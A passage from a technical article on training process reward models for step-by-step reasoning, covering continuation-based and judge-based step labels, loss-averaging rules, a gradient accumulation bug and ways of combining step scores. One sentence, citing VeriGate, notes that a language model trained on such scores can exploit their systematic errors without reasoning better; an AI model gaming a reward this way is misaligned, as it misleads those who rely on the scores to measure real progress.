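Despite this noise, the labels were useful for choosing solutions. With 256 samples per problem from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, Wang and colleagues' process reward model picked a correct answer for 44.5% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 40.4% for an outcome reward model. On MATH problems, it also beat a model trained on PRM800K. They attribute this to their dataset being four times as large and its solutions being more similar to the ones being tested than PRM800K's GPT-4 solutions were.

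They also report that step labels are more data-efficient, beating outcome labels by about 4 percentage points at 10,000 training examples. This comparison counts labelled solutions but not the continuations sampled to label their steps. The same compute could have produced many more complete solutions for the outcome model, so the result doesn't show that step labels use compute more efficiently.

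### Binary cross-entropy with a fractional label

BCE accepts fractional labels here just as it accepts annotators' vote shares. If k of N continuations are correct, the label is q = k/N instead of 0 or 1, and the gradient on the logit is p − q. For a step with six correct continuations out of eight, the gradient is zero at p = 0.75, where the loss is still 0.562. A training loss well above zero is therefore normal with fractional labels, and comparing it with the loss from hard labels is not very informative.

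The sampling noise in q averages out over many similar prefixes, so the head learns the prefix value. A per-token outcome model has the same target. Its copied label is a fractional label with N = 1, where the rest of the solution is the only continuation. Sampling eight continuations reduces the noise, from a standard deviation of 0.50 to 0.18 when the prefix value is 0.5. If the completer is the model that wrote the solutions, a process reward model trained on fractional labels is an outcome reward model with less noisy labels and fewer scoring positions.

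Wang and colleagues found no substantial difference between reward models trained on hard labels and those trained on fractional labels. They used hard labels in their main experiments for convenience, because they could then train with ordinary next-token prediction, using one token for "has potential" and another for "no potential".

### Noise in the labels, and filtering it

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) of Alibaba's Qwen team tested these labels at a larger scale in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on labels from different sources and evaluated them in two ways. In best-of-8 selection, the model picks one of eight solutions, and only the final answer counts. In ProcessBench, it must find the first wrong step or conclude that there is none. The score is an F1, here the harmonic mean of the accuracy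 on solutions with an error and on solutions without one.

| Source of step labels | Training examples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Continuations, new data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge, same new data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human annotators, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

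Human labels gave the best ProcessBench score with the smallest dataset. Excluding the Math-Shepherd data, the ranking on ProcessBench is the reverse of the ranking on best-of-8. Choosing the most common of the eight answers was right 66.2% of the time, more often than choosing with any of the four reward models.

Zhang and colleagues explain the noise by distinguishing a reward model, which evaluates whether the current step is correct, from a value model, which predicts whether the solution will succeed. Labels from continuations train a value model. The paper's results fit this explanation. The model trained on the new continuation labels classified 91.2% of error-free solutions as error-free on GSM8K's easy problems, but only 41.3% on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems. For the model trained on human labels, the rate fell only from 95.3% to 87.3%. With hard labels and N = 8, a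 calibrated score falls below 0.5 when the prefix value is below about 8%, which can easily happen after a correct step in an olympiad problem.

The model trained on Math-Shepherd data had the opposite problem on Omni-MATH, another olympiad-level set. It recognised 95.0% of the error-free solutions but located the error in only 4.0% of the flawed ones. Continuation labels can therefore make a model too strict or too lenient, depending on the problems and the completer.

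Solutions with a right answer and a flawed step are a direct test, because their chance of success looks high despite the flaw. In the ProcessBench solutions of this kind, the model trained on Math-Shepherd data found the flawed step 3.8% of the time, compared with 38.2% for the model trained on PRM800K. Best-of-8 can't reveal this weakness, because it counts any solution with a right answer as a success.

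To reduce the noise, Zhang and colleagues also had a 72-billion-parameter language model judge every step. They kept a solution only if the judge's labels and the continuation labels agreed on where the first error was, which left about 40% of the 860,000 examples. A model trained on these did far better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the continuation labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

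They also compared hard and fractional labels on a set of 3 million examples, which filtering reduced to 1.5 million. Before filtering, the two kinds of label gave similar results. Afterwards, hard labels were substantially better on both tests. One reason they give is that many correct steps have fractional labels well below 1, which blurs the line between right and wrong steps. This wouldn't be a problem for a value model, which should give a correct step a score of 0.25 if only a quarter of continuations from it succeed. The experiment also changed the loss, using cross-entropy for hard labels and squared error for fractional ones. Both losses are lowest when the prediction equals the average label, so the change of loss is probably not the main cause of the difference, but the experiment can't rule it out.

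Zhang and colleagues also tried stricter thresholds, such as labelling a step 1 only if at least half of its continuations were right. Results on both tests got worse as the threshold rose. This makes sense for finding errors, because a strict threshold assigns 0 to many correct steps on hard problems. Their final 7-billion-parameter model, trained on filtered hard labels, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% on best-of-8.

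Filtering removes the examples on which the two methods disagree, and these are likely to include the most uncertain steps. A head trained on the rest will probably be too confident on ordinary solutions, which is a problem for anyone who wants probabilities. Removing the influence of future success is also not always desirable. Zhang and colleagues point out that a value model suits search, where the aim is to choose the partial solution most likely to succeed.

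Later work has applied step labels outside mathematics, where "correct" has to be redefined. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a model to label the steps of systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. The model writes its reasons before each label, and a step must both follow logically and be supported by the retrieved passages. *BioPRM* (2026) judges every annotated step of a biological laboratory protocol, predicts the type of error, and judges the whole protocol separately. Imperfect labels matter more when the scores are used as rewards. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a language model trained directly on such scores can exploit their systematic errors without reasoning any better.

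### ToolComp: step labels for a model that uses tools

*ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues at Scale AI, 2025) compared several ways of placing the labels. Its benchmark has 485 questions that require a chain of calls to tools such as web search, a calculator or Python. In each step, the model writes a thought, an action (the tool to use) and the action's input, and the tool then returns an observation. For example, the thought might be "I need the area of Chad", the action "Wiki Search", the input "Chad" and the observation the opening of the article.

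To make training data, Nath and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write each step and GPT-4o judge the step's thought, action and input. When GPT-4o found a fault, it rewrote the step, and Llama continued from the corrected version. Each correction produced a rejected step and a preferred step with the same history, for 14,932 pairs in total.

They put a linear head on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and read it at special tokens. Although the data was paired, they applied BCE to each step separately instead of using the pairwise loss, labelling the preferred step 1 and the rejected step 0. This gives the scores an absolute scale, though with an artificial base rate of 50%. Labelling the rejected step 0 is reasonable here because GPT-4o had judged it faulty, not merely worse than another step.

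The process reward model has four versions. In the two full-step versions, each step has one special token, either after the observation or just before it. In the two sub-step versions, a special token follows each part of the step, for four tokens with the observation and three without. The loss is the average BCE over an example's special tokens. Suppose GPT-4o labels a step's thought and action 1 and its input 0, and the logits after the three parts are 2, 1 and 0.5. The sub-step losses are 0.127, 0.313 and 0.974, and their average is 0.471. In a full-step version, the whole step is labelled 0, and a single logit of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.974.

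To test the models, Nath and colleagues generated 50 attempts at each question and discarded those without a final answer. They repeatedly drew random sets of 30 attempts and measured how often the highest-scoring attempt was right, which they call rank@1 accuracy. The table shows results for attempts by a version of Llama fine-tuned on the corrected solutions.

| Placement of the labels | Special tokens per step | Rank@1 accuracy |
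|---|---|---|
| Full step, with observation | 1 | 60.25% |
| Full step, without observation | 1 | 55.43% |
| Sub-steps, with observation | 4 | 49.48% |
| Sub-steps, without observation | 3 | 45.70% |

Including the observation helped by 4 to 5 percentage points. This is plausible because an error message or an empty search result is good evidence that the call was wrong. Full-step labels beat sub-step labels by about 10 points. Nath and colleagues suggest that sub-step labels may be noisy or too detailed, and that a coarser label leaves the model freer to learn what makes a step good.

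They also trained an outcome reward model, with one special token at the end of each complete attempt. On attempts by the original Llama model, the best process reward model reached 42.65% and the outcome model 23.89%. On attempts by the fine-tuned model, they report an 11-point gap, which puts the outcome model at about 49%. By that figure, one sub-step version only matched the outcome model and the other did worse. The process model's advantage was largest on questions that needed nine or more tool calls.

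The outcome model's labels put it at a disadvantage. Its negative examples were Llama's original attempts and its positive examples were the fully corrected ones, so a label of 0 meant that GPT-4o had changed something, even if the original answer was right. An outcome model labelled in the more usual way, by checking the final answer, might have done better.

The process model's result depends heavily on how the step scores are reduced to one score for the attempt. Nath and colleagues tried four ways of doing this with the best version of the model, again on attempts by the fine-tuned model.

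| Score for the whole attempt | Rank@1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Highest step score | 60.25% |
| Average step score | 25.74% |
| Lowest step score | 23.68% |
| Product of the step scores | 23.06% |

The process model would have been far behind the outcome model with any method but the first. Nath and colleagues explain that the lowest and the average score penalise an attempt for a wrong step even if the model later recovers, and that the product favours short attempts. The highest score tends to come from a late step, which they consider a better sign of success. But it ignores every other step, so an attempt with one excellent step and five bad ones can still rank highest. The highest score may work mainly because late steps show whether the attempt is about to succeed, which would make it a kind of outcome score.

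They also measured these choices on the benchmark itself. The process model's 60.25% is the best result across several placements and aggregation methods, while the outcome model had only one of each. This probably inflates the process model's score, although selection alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one on the original Llama's attempts.

GPT-4o wrote every preferred step and Llama wrote every rejected one, so a head could lower its loss by learning to recognise the writer. Because the pairs include only steps that GPT-4o corrected, no step written by Llama has the label 1 in training. In the test, Llama writes all the steps. The scores may still rank attempts well, but there is little reason to interpret a score of 0.8 as an 80% chance that a step is correct.

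ToolComp is also weak evidence about averaging the loss over several positions. As Nath and colleagues describe the training, only the two sub-step versions average several positions within a step, and these were less accurate. But they also used more detailed labels, and the head had to score a thought before the action was in its input. Any of these differences could explain the lower accuracy. A cleaner test would copy the full-step label to all four special tokens and compare the result with training on a single token at the end of the step.

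## Averaging the loss over several positions in one sequence

A solution with several labels has a loss at each scoring position, but the optimiser needs one number for the whole batch. Training code combines the losses in one of three common ways. The choice determines how much each label counts and can change the probability that the head learns.

### Three rules

Suppose a batch contains two sequences. The short one has two labelled positions, with losses of 0.2 and 0.4. The long one has eight, each with a loss of 1.0. In general, a batch has N sequences, where sequence i has n_i labelled positions and a loss ℓ_it at position t.

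- The sum rule adds up the losses in each sequence and averages over sequences: (1/N) Σ_i Σ_t ℓ_it. Here that is (0.6 + 8.0) / 2 = 4.3.
- Per-sequence averaging takes the mean within each sequence first: (1/N) Σ_i (1/n_i) Σ_t ℓ_it. Here that is (0.3 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.65.
- Per-position averaging divides the total loss by the total number of labels: Σ_i Σ_t ℓ_it / Σ_i n_i. Here that is 8.6 / 10 = 0.86.

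| Rule | Loss | Weight of each label, short sequence | Weight of each label, long sequence | Long sequence's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 80% |
| Per-sequence averaging | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 50% |
| Per-position averaging | 0.86 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 80% |

In this batch, the sum rule and per-position averaging differ only by a factor of 5, the average number of labels per sequence. An optimiser like AdamW would largely cancel this factor if it were constant, but it changes from batch to batch because per-position averaging divides by the number of labels in each batch. A label in a batch with 10 labels therefore counts ten times as much as a label in a batch with 100.

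All three rules appear in Lambert's chapter on reward models. The formula for outcome models averages within each sequence, the formula for process models sums over steps, and the example code for both averages over every labelled position in the batch. Someone who implements the outcome formula will train a different model from someone who copies the code, unless every sequence has the same number of labels.

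When the numbers of labelled positions are equal, the rules differ only by a constant factor. TRL's option to train only on the last step makes them equal. TRL still labels every step of the evaluation data, so the evaluation loss then covers positions that training ignored. ToolComp can't show which rule is best, because every step had the same number of special tokens within each version of its process model.

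### How gradient accumulation changes the rule

A large batch may not fit in a GPU's memory. Gradient accumulation splits it into micro-batches, adds up their gradients, and updates the weights once at the end. In the example from Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation*, four micro-batches of eight sequences replace one batch of 32. The update should be the same as for the full batch.

Gradient accumulation often gives the wrong result when the loss is meant to be averaged per position. Suppose the short sequence, with a mean loss of 0.3, is in one micro-batch and the long one, with a mean loss of 1.0, is in another. The code averages the two means and gets 0.65, which is the per-sequence average, not the per-position average the developer wanted. The mistake is easy to miss because the program doesn't crash and 0.65 is a plausible loss. muellerzr points out in *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation,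 and the dreaded lack of reproducability* that taking a mean in each micro-batch assumes that all micro-batches have the same number of labels. With several sequences per micro-batch, the result is a mixture of per-position and per-sequence averaging.

The error was widespread until recently. *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), by the fine-tuning software maker Unsloth, credits Zhaofeng with finding it in 2021 and Benjamin Marie with rediscovering it in October 2024. Unsloth reproduced it by training a language model with 16 sequences per update, split into micro-batches of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 sequences. Training loss was higher when the update was split into more micro-batches. When Unsloth removed the denominator and summed the losses, all the loss curves coincided.

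Unsloth also measured how far the trained LoRA weights were from those of a full-batch run. The distance grew from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the number of micro-batches increased, and correcting the denominator reduced it by more than a factor of ten. These distances are hard to interpret without knowing how large the weights were, so they don't show how much worse the finished model was.

The faulty loss can be too high or too low, so a developer can't recognise the error by its direction. Unsloth's post includes a proof that the faulty loss is always too high, but the proof treats every sequence as having the same total loss, which gives short sequences a higher loss per token. In the example above, the short sequence has the lower loss per label, and the faulty loss is too low.

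The remedy is to divide each micro-batch's summed loss by the total number of labels across all the micro-batches. The short sequence then contributes 0.6/10 and the long one 8.0/10, which gives 0.86 again. Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) announced this change to the Transformers library a day after Unsloth's post. According to the current documentation, the library's Trainer passes the total label count to any loss function that accepts it. Otherwise, it divides by the number of micro-batches, which produces the mean of means.

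For process reward models, the result depends on code that the developer may never look at. An August 2025 copy of TRL's process trainer has no loss function of its own; it inherits its behaviour from Transformers and uses the loss built into the model. OpenR's *Supervised Training for PRMs* also passes its model to a standard Trainer. Hugging Face planned to correct the most popular models first and the others later, so the behaviour may vary between models and versions. Lambert's example code averages over whatever batch it receives and does not accept a count as input, so anyone who adds gradient accumulation to it will introduce the error.

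A short test is more reliable than reading the code. It checks whether the gradient from a short and a long sequence in one batch matches the gradient with each in its own micro-batch. The test is also worth running across GPUs, since each GPU handles its own micro-batch. The example in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* trains a process reward model on eight GPUs. An evaluation loss that changes with the batch size is a warning sign. A user who reported this in the forum thread *[Trainer] Evaluation loss changes with batch size* found that the library averaged over tokens, while the user's own code averaged over sequences.

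Fireworks AI lets developers divide the accumulated gradients by the number of tokens in the loss (the default) or by the number of sequences, or leave them undivided. If the loss is a sum over tokens, dividing by the number of sequences gives the sum rule, or 4.3 in the example. Per-sequence averaging also requires dividing each sequence's sum by n_i inside the loss.

### The score that minimises a weighted loss

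Without weights, BCE is lowest when the score equals the share of positive labels among the cases that the model can't tell apart. Now give each case a weight w. The slope of the average loss with respect to the logit becomes E[w(p − y)], where E means the average over those cases. Setting it to zero gives

p* = E[w·y] / E[w].

This is the share of positives by weight instead of by number. If q is the ordinary share, w₁ the average weight of the positive cases and w₀ that of the negative ones, the formula becomes

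p* / (1 − p*) = [q / (1 − q)] · (w₁ / w₀).

Weighting therefore adds ln(w₁/w₀) to the best logit.

A weight that depends only on the text available to the head at that position does not change the best score, because all the cases the head cannot tell apart have the same weight, and it cancels. For example, a developer can double the weight of hard problems, or of every third step, and the best score is still q. Such weights do affect where a network with limited capacity is most accurate, because training reduces the heavily weighted errors first.

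A weight that depends on the unseen rest of the sequence can be larger on average for one label than for the other. Per-sequence averaging can have this problem because it gives each position weight 1/n_i, and n_i, the number of labelled positions in the sequence, can't be determined from a partial solution. The sum rule avoids this problem by giving every label in the dataset the same weight.

Class weights, which depend on the label itself, shift the logit too, as do the neighbour-based weights of Zhou and colleagues.

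### When wrong solutions run longer

Suppose many solutions share an opening. Half of them end correctly after 5 labelled positions in total, and half end wrongly after 20. Every position carries the outcome label, so the prefix value at the shared opening is 0.50. Under per-sequence averaging, the right solutions have weight 1/5 there and the wrong ones 1/20:

p* = (0.5 × 1/5) / (0.5 × 1/5 + 0.5 × 1/20) = 0.100 / 0.125 = 0.80.

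The head that minimizes the loss is therefore badly overconfident, and more data of the same kind won't help. If the correct solutions were the long ones, the score that minimizes the loss would be 0.20.

The distortion disappears at the end of the solution, where its full length is available to the head. The average score over new solutions would therefore be 0.80 at the shared opening and 0.50 at the last token, so the label-free drift test described earlier can detect the problem.

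Per-position averaging has a weaker version of the same bias when batches are small, because a long solution raises the label count of its own batch and so lowers the weight of its own labels. The table gives the best score at the shared opening, assuming every sequence in the batch comes from this half-and-half mixture.

| Sequences per batch | Best score under per-position averaging |
|---|---|
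| 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.52 |

When each batch contains one sequence, per-position and per-sequence averaging are identical. With faulty gradient accumulation, the bias depends on the micro-batch size, so a developer who trains on one long solution at a time gets the full bias, however large the nominal batch is. Dividing every batch's summed loss by the same fixed number, such as the average number of labels per batch, removes the bias completely.

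### When labels stop at the first error

Step labels can create the opposite bias when they stop at the first error, as they do in most of PRM800K. Suppose 90% of third steps are correct, given that the first two were. Solutions with a correct third step go on without errors to step 10, and so have ten labels. Solutions with a wrong third step have three. Under per-sequence averaging, the best score for the third step is

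p* = (0.9 × 1/10) / (0.9 × 1/10 + 0.1 × 1/3) = 0.090 / 0.123 = 0.73.

The correct score is 0.90, so the head's score is too low. The bias comes from dividing by a count that depends on the label. Stopping early does not cause it by itself, since whether the third step has a label depends on the first two steps, which are available to the head. With equal weights, the best score would be 0.90.

It is more realistic to allow errors after the third step as well. Suppose every step has a 10% chance of being the first error, and solutions without an error have ten steps. The correct score is then 0.90 at every step, but per-sequence averaging gives these:

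| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score under per-sequence averaging | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The scores rise through a flawless solution even though the risk of an error is the same at every step. The first step has the largest bias, because an error there leaves the solution with a single label, which gets all of its weight. If some first steps were only 80% likely to be right and nothing else changed, the score that minimizes the loss for them would be 0.43. A method that locates the error at the first step scoring below 0.5 would then reject steps that are usually correct.

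One way to avoid this is to label the later steps too. In the default mode of the annotation tool described in Potato's *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)*, the annotator clicks the first wrong step and the tool labels the others. If every step after the error counts as wrong, each solution has as many labels as steps. If every solution has ten steps, the best score for the third step is again 0.90. Any difference in length between right and wrong solutions would still cause a bias, as in the previous example. The extra labels also have a drawback under per-position averaging, because a solution with an early error contributes a long run of zeros that contain little new information.

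### The case for counting sequences equally

The main argument for per-sequence averaging is that labels within one sequence tend to agree, so eight labels from one solution provide less information than eight labels from eight solutions.

Effective sample size makes this precise. Suppose the errors y − p at n positions of a sequence have the same variance s² and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is s²·[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n. The average of m independent errors has variance s²/m, so the n labels are worth

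n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, eight labels are worth 1.78, and no number of labels is worth more than 2. To estimate a shared quantity from several sequences with the least noise, each sequence should get weight in proportion to n_eff. For the short and long sequences from the start of this section, that gives:

| Correlation ρ | Effective labels, short sequence (2) | Effective labels, long sequence (8) | Long sequence's share of the weight |
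|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 8.00 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 4.71 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.78 | 57% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |

Per-position averaging is therefore the least noisy choice when errors are independent, and per-sequence averaging is the least noisy when they are identical. Errors in real data will usually fall between these two cases.

Positions that share a copied outcome label have strongly correlated errors. For a calibrated head, the correlation between the errors at two tokens is the square root of the outcome variance remaining at the later token divided by that remaining at the earlier one. In the pencil example, the variance is 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.172 just before the model writes the result of 36 − 8. Just after, it averages 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.056, so the correlation across that token is √(0.056/0.172) = 0.57. Most tokens barely change the variance,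 so the correlation between neighbouring errors is usually close to 1.

Separate judgements of each step should be less correlated, since a new step can introduce a new error. But the correlation won't be zero, because a head that represents one problem poorly will probably make similar errors at every step of that problem. The closest practical example is InstructGPT's overfitting on correlated pairs from the same prompt, although those pairs are comparisons between responses, not positions in one sequence.

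Under per-position averaging, a single very long and unusual solution can also determine most of an update. The gradient on a label's logit is 0.63 for a loss of 1.0, 0.33 for a loss of 0.4 and 0.18 for a loss of 0.2. The long sequence's gradients add up to 5.06 and the short one's to 0.51. If the hidden states are similar and the gradients point the same way, the long sequence supplies 91% of the update under per-position averaging, compared with 71% under per-sequence averaging.

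Per-sequence averaging reduces noise but adds bias from unseen length. Noise shrinks as the dataset grows, but this bias does not. Per-sequence averaging is easiest to defend for small datasets with a few very long sequences, or when only the order of finished solutions matters. Weighting every position equally and using larger batches is safer for anyone who wants to interpret mid-solution scores as probabilities.

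### Weights by position

Weights that depend only on the position counted from the start can limit the influence of long sequences without causing the bias. For example, the first label can have weight 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. The short sequence then has a total weight of 1.5 and the long one 2.72, so the long one's share of the total is 64% instead of 80%. Right and wrong solutions have the same weight at each position in their shared opening, so the best score there stays at 0.50. However, late positions get little weight, and those are often the ones a developer cares about most.

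Weighting labels by their distance from the end behaves differently. Suppose the last label has weight 1 and each earlier label has 0.9 times the weight of the next. At the third position, the solutions with 5 labels have weight 0.9² = 0.81 and those with 20 have 0.9¹⁷ = 0.17, so the best score is 0.83. Weighting each label by the fraction of the solution completed gives 0.80, the same as per-sequence averaging.

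The same problem can arise less obviously when a developer saves computation by keeping five randomly chosen labels from each solution. Every kept label has equal weight, but a label from a 5-position solution is certain to be kept, while one from a 20-position solution has a 25% chance. The best score at the shared opening is again 0.80. Keeping each label with the same fixed probability avoids this, as does choosing positions in advance, such as tokens 50, 100 and 200.

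### Combining token-level and sequence-level losses

Some developers add a loss for the whole sequence to the losses at individual positions. If both use the outcome label and the sequence-level loss applies at the last token, the combined loss is a weighted sum of the position losses. For example, giving half the weight to the last token and spreading the other half evenly over all 100 tokens gives the last token a weight of 0.505 and each of the others 0.005. The extra weight on the last token is harmless because the end of the solution is visible there. Spreading the other half evenly divides it by the sequence length, which brings back the bias of per-sequence averaging at earlier tokens.

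Combining the two losses is more complicated when they have different labels. In *Token-level Proximal Policy Optimization for Query Generation*, Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model for a system that suggests web searches based on a user's history. Llama 3 70B labelled each word of a suggested query as relevant (2), irrelevant (1) or a separator such as a comma (0), and also gave the whole query a label. The reward model's loss is a weighted sum of a token-level loss, which is cross-entropy over the three classes, and a query-level loss, which is the squared difference between the average of the predicted token labels and the query's label.

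In the published formulas, the token-level loss is a sum over tokens, while the query-level loss uses their average. Doubling the number of tokens in a query therefore roughly doubles its token-level loss but doesn't increase its query-level loss, so the balance between the two depends on query length as well as the chosen weights. The two losses can also conflict. A query with eight relevant tokens and two commas has an average token label of 1.6. If the query itself is labelled 2, a model that predicts every token label perfectly still has a query-level loss of 0.16.

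Ouyang and colleagues varied the weight on the token-level loss between 0 and 1 and plotted the evaluation loss. The final loss was lower with higher weights, and it fell furthest during training with weights of 0.4 to 0.6. They conclude that a balance of the token-level and query-level losses is best. But changing the weight also changes the loss being plotted. If a model has a token-level loss of 0.3 and a query-level loss of 0.8, its combined loss is 0.70 at a weight of 0.2 and 0.40 at a weight of 0.8, although the model is the same. A fair comparison would measure every model with one fixed metric, such as AUC on the query labels.

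### Evidence from experiments

The biases above were derived mathematically, and no published experiment seems to have tested them by training reward heads that differ only in the averaging rule. The closest controlled comparison uses a different kind of model. *ChronoReplay* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes Qwen3-VL-8B to answer spatial questions about video, such as how far away a sofa is. The training data mix 33,180 single questions with 6,381 longer episodes, which contain 45,006 questions in total. The comparison keeps the data and training budget fixed and changes how the losses are combined.

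| Weighting of the loss | Average score over three benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Every answer token counts equally | 54.10 |
| Every answer counts equally | 55.57 |
| Every answer is averaged over its tokens, with fixed shares for the two kinds of data | 56.86 |

Averaging the loss within each answer gained about 1.5 points over weighting all tokens equally, which fits the concern that long sequences dominate. Setting each of the two kinds of data's share of the total weight gained another 1.3 points, and this gain appeared on all three benchmarks in each of three repeated runs. The best setting gave the episodes a third of the weight.

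Hu and colleagues weighted every question equally instead of averaging within episodes, so an episode with ten questions had ten times the weight of an episode with one. Their best recipe thus uses per-sequence averaging for the tokens of an answer and per-position averaging for the questions of an episode. This makes sense in terms of effective sample size, since the tokens of one answer usually depend on each other more than separate questions do.

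These results measure the accuracy of generated answers, so they are weak evidence about whether a reward head's scores match observed frequencies. A direct test would take fairly little compute. One could train two heads on the same PRM800K solutions, one with per-sequence averaging and one with equal weights, and compare each head's average score with the share of correct steps separately for step 1, step 2 and so on. If the derivation is right, the head with per-sequence averaging will score early steps too low, and the gap will shrink toward the end of the solutions.

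## From step scores to one score for a solution

A process reward model gives a ten-step solution ten scores. To choose between solutions or filter a dataset, a developer has to reduce each solution's scores to one. In ToolComp, the same model's accuracy ranged from 23% to 60% depending on the rule used to do this.

Five rules for combining step scores are common: the last score, the minimum, the product, the mean and the maximum. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), whose *VersaPRM* scores reasoning in many subjects, consider the last score, the minimum and the mean. The table applies all five to three invented solutions to one problem, with each rule's choice in bold.

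| Rule | Scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | Scores 0.99, 0.60, 0.95 | Scores 0.8, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.90 | **0.95** | 0.80 |
| Minimum | **0.90** | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.59 | 0.56 | **0.64** |
| Mean | **0.90** | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Maximum | 0.90 | **0.99** | 0.80 |

### Which rule the labels justify

If the labels stop at the first error, each score s_i is the probability that step i is correct given that all earlier steps are. The chain rule of probability then gives

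P(no error) = s₁ · s₂ · … · s_T.

Multiplying five step scores of 0.9 gives 0.59, and multiplying twenty gives 0.12. The steps don't have to be independent, because each score is already conditional on the earlier steps being correct. But the product assumes that later steps provide no evidence about earlier ones. If step 8 gives a negative number of pencils, an earlier step was probably wrong, but the earlier scores can't reflect this because a causal model computes them without access to step 8.

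*Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) also uses the product of the step scores as the score for a whole solution. If every step has the same risk of error, longer solutions are more likely to contain one, so they should score lower, as they do with the product. However, small errors in the step scores compound. If each of twenty steps is 99% likely to be correct but the head outputs 0.97 for each, the product is 0.54 instead of 0.82.

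With prefix values, the solution's score should be the last value, because it is already the probability that the whole solution is right. If the value is 0.9 after each of twenty steps, the solution has a 90% chance of being right, but multiplying the values gives 0.12 because it counts the same 10% risk twenty times. A correct product would multiply the first value by the ratio of each later value to the one before it, and everything except the last value would cancel.

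| What the labels record | Rule | What the result estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each step is correct, up to the first error | Product | P(no error) |
| Whether any error has occurred so far | Last | P(no error) |
| The outcome, or the share of continuations that are right | Last | P(right answer) |
| Whether any of N continuations is right | Last | P(right answer) |

At the end of a solution there is nothing left to sample, so the hard label is the outcome. The last row is therefore consistent with hard labels inflating the scores in the middle of a solution.

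The minimum, mean and maximum of the step scores can be used to rank solutions, but they aren't probabilities that a solution is correct. When labels stop at the first error, the probability of no error is the product of the step scores, so the minimum is only an upper limit on it. Noise also makes the minimum favour short solutions. If each score independently has a 5% chance of being much too low, at least one score will be much too low in 23% of five-step solutions and 64% of twenty-step solutions.

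With prefix values, the minimum also depends on how hard the problem is. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, even a correct solution starts with a value near 0.1, so its minimum can't be higher than that. The minimum may still rank solutions to that problem, but a filter with one threshold for all problems would discard them.

Like the maximum, the mean can be high even when a solution contains a fatal error. A solution with nineteen steps scored 1 and one scored 0 averages 0.95, so it ranks above a solution with 0.9 at every step.

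### Published comparisons

Early comparisons found little difference between the product and the minimum. Lightman and colleagues used each to choose from 1,860 solutions per problem on 500 MATH problems. They chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. When they counted neutral steps as incorrect, the figures were 77.4% and 77.8%. These gaps amount to two or three problems. Wang and colleagues cited this work when they chose the minimum for *Math-Shepherd*.

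Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, found that the last score did better than either. This is expected, because they had trained their model with BCE on fractional labels from 16 continuations per step, so its scores were prefix values. Even when they used only its last score, the process reward model beat an outcome reward model. They suggest that the labels on earlier steps helped mainly by improving the model's internal representations.

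Zhang and colleagues of the Qwen team recommend using the last step's score for models trained on continuation labels, and the product or minimum of the step scores for models trained on judgements of each step. They say their experiments support this, but the detailed results are mixed. The table shows best-of-8 accuracy, averaged over seven benchmarks, on solutions from a 7-billion-parameter generator.

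| Reward model | Labels | Last | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | continuations | 64.1% | 64.2% | 64.5% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | continuations | 63.9% | 64.2% | 63.4% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | continuations | 63.1% | 64.9% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on Math-Shepherd data | continuations | 65.4% | 64.3% | 64.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on PRM800K | human | 64.7% | 64.9% | 65.6% |
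| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | continuations, filtered by a judge | 66.1% | 67.6% | 67.1% |

The last score was the worst choice for the final two models, as the argument predicts. But it was the best for only one of the four models trained on unfiltered continuation labels, and on solutions from a 72-billion-parameter generator, the product did better for all four. Much of the disagreement with the argument comes from one benchmark, MMLU STEM, which includes science questions. Without it, the last score is the best rule for three of the four on the smaller generator's solutions. These models learned from mathematics problems, so they may not judge final answers as well in science.

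Different rules can also give the same score. For four of the public models that the Qwen team tested, the lowest score was at the final step in more than 40% of solutions, so the minimum and the last score were equal. The team takes this as a sign that such models mostly judge the answer rather than the steps.

Newer comparisons also find small differences between the sensible rules. For the model in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), the last score beat the product by 0.1 and 1.0 percentage points with two generators and tied with a third. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) reports that the mean did slightly better than the minimum and that the maximum did poorly. The maximum did well in ToolComp, but its agents could recover from a bad step, whereas a good step in a proof can't fix an error elsewhere.

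*Grounding the Score* (2026), on reward models for images and text, prefers the geometric mean, which is the T-th root of the product for T steps. This removes the penalty on length, since a solution whose steps all score 0.9 gets 0.9 whether it has five steps or twenty. The score is no longer the probability of an error-free solution, but the geometric mean was the best or nearly the best of five rules for choosing among eight solutions.

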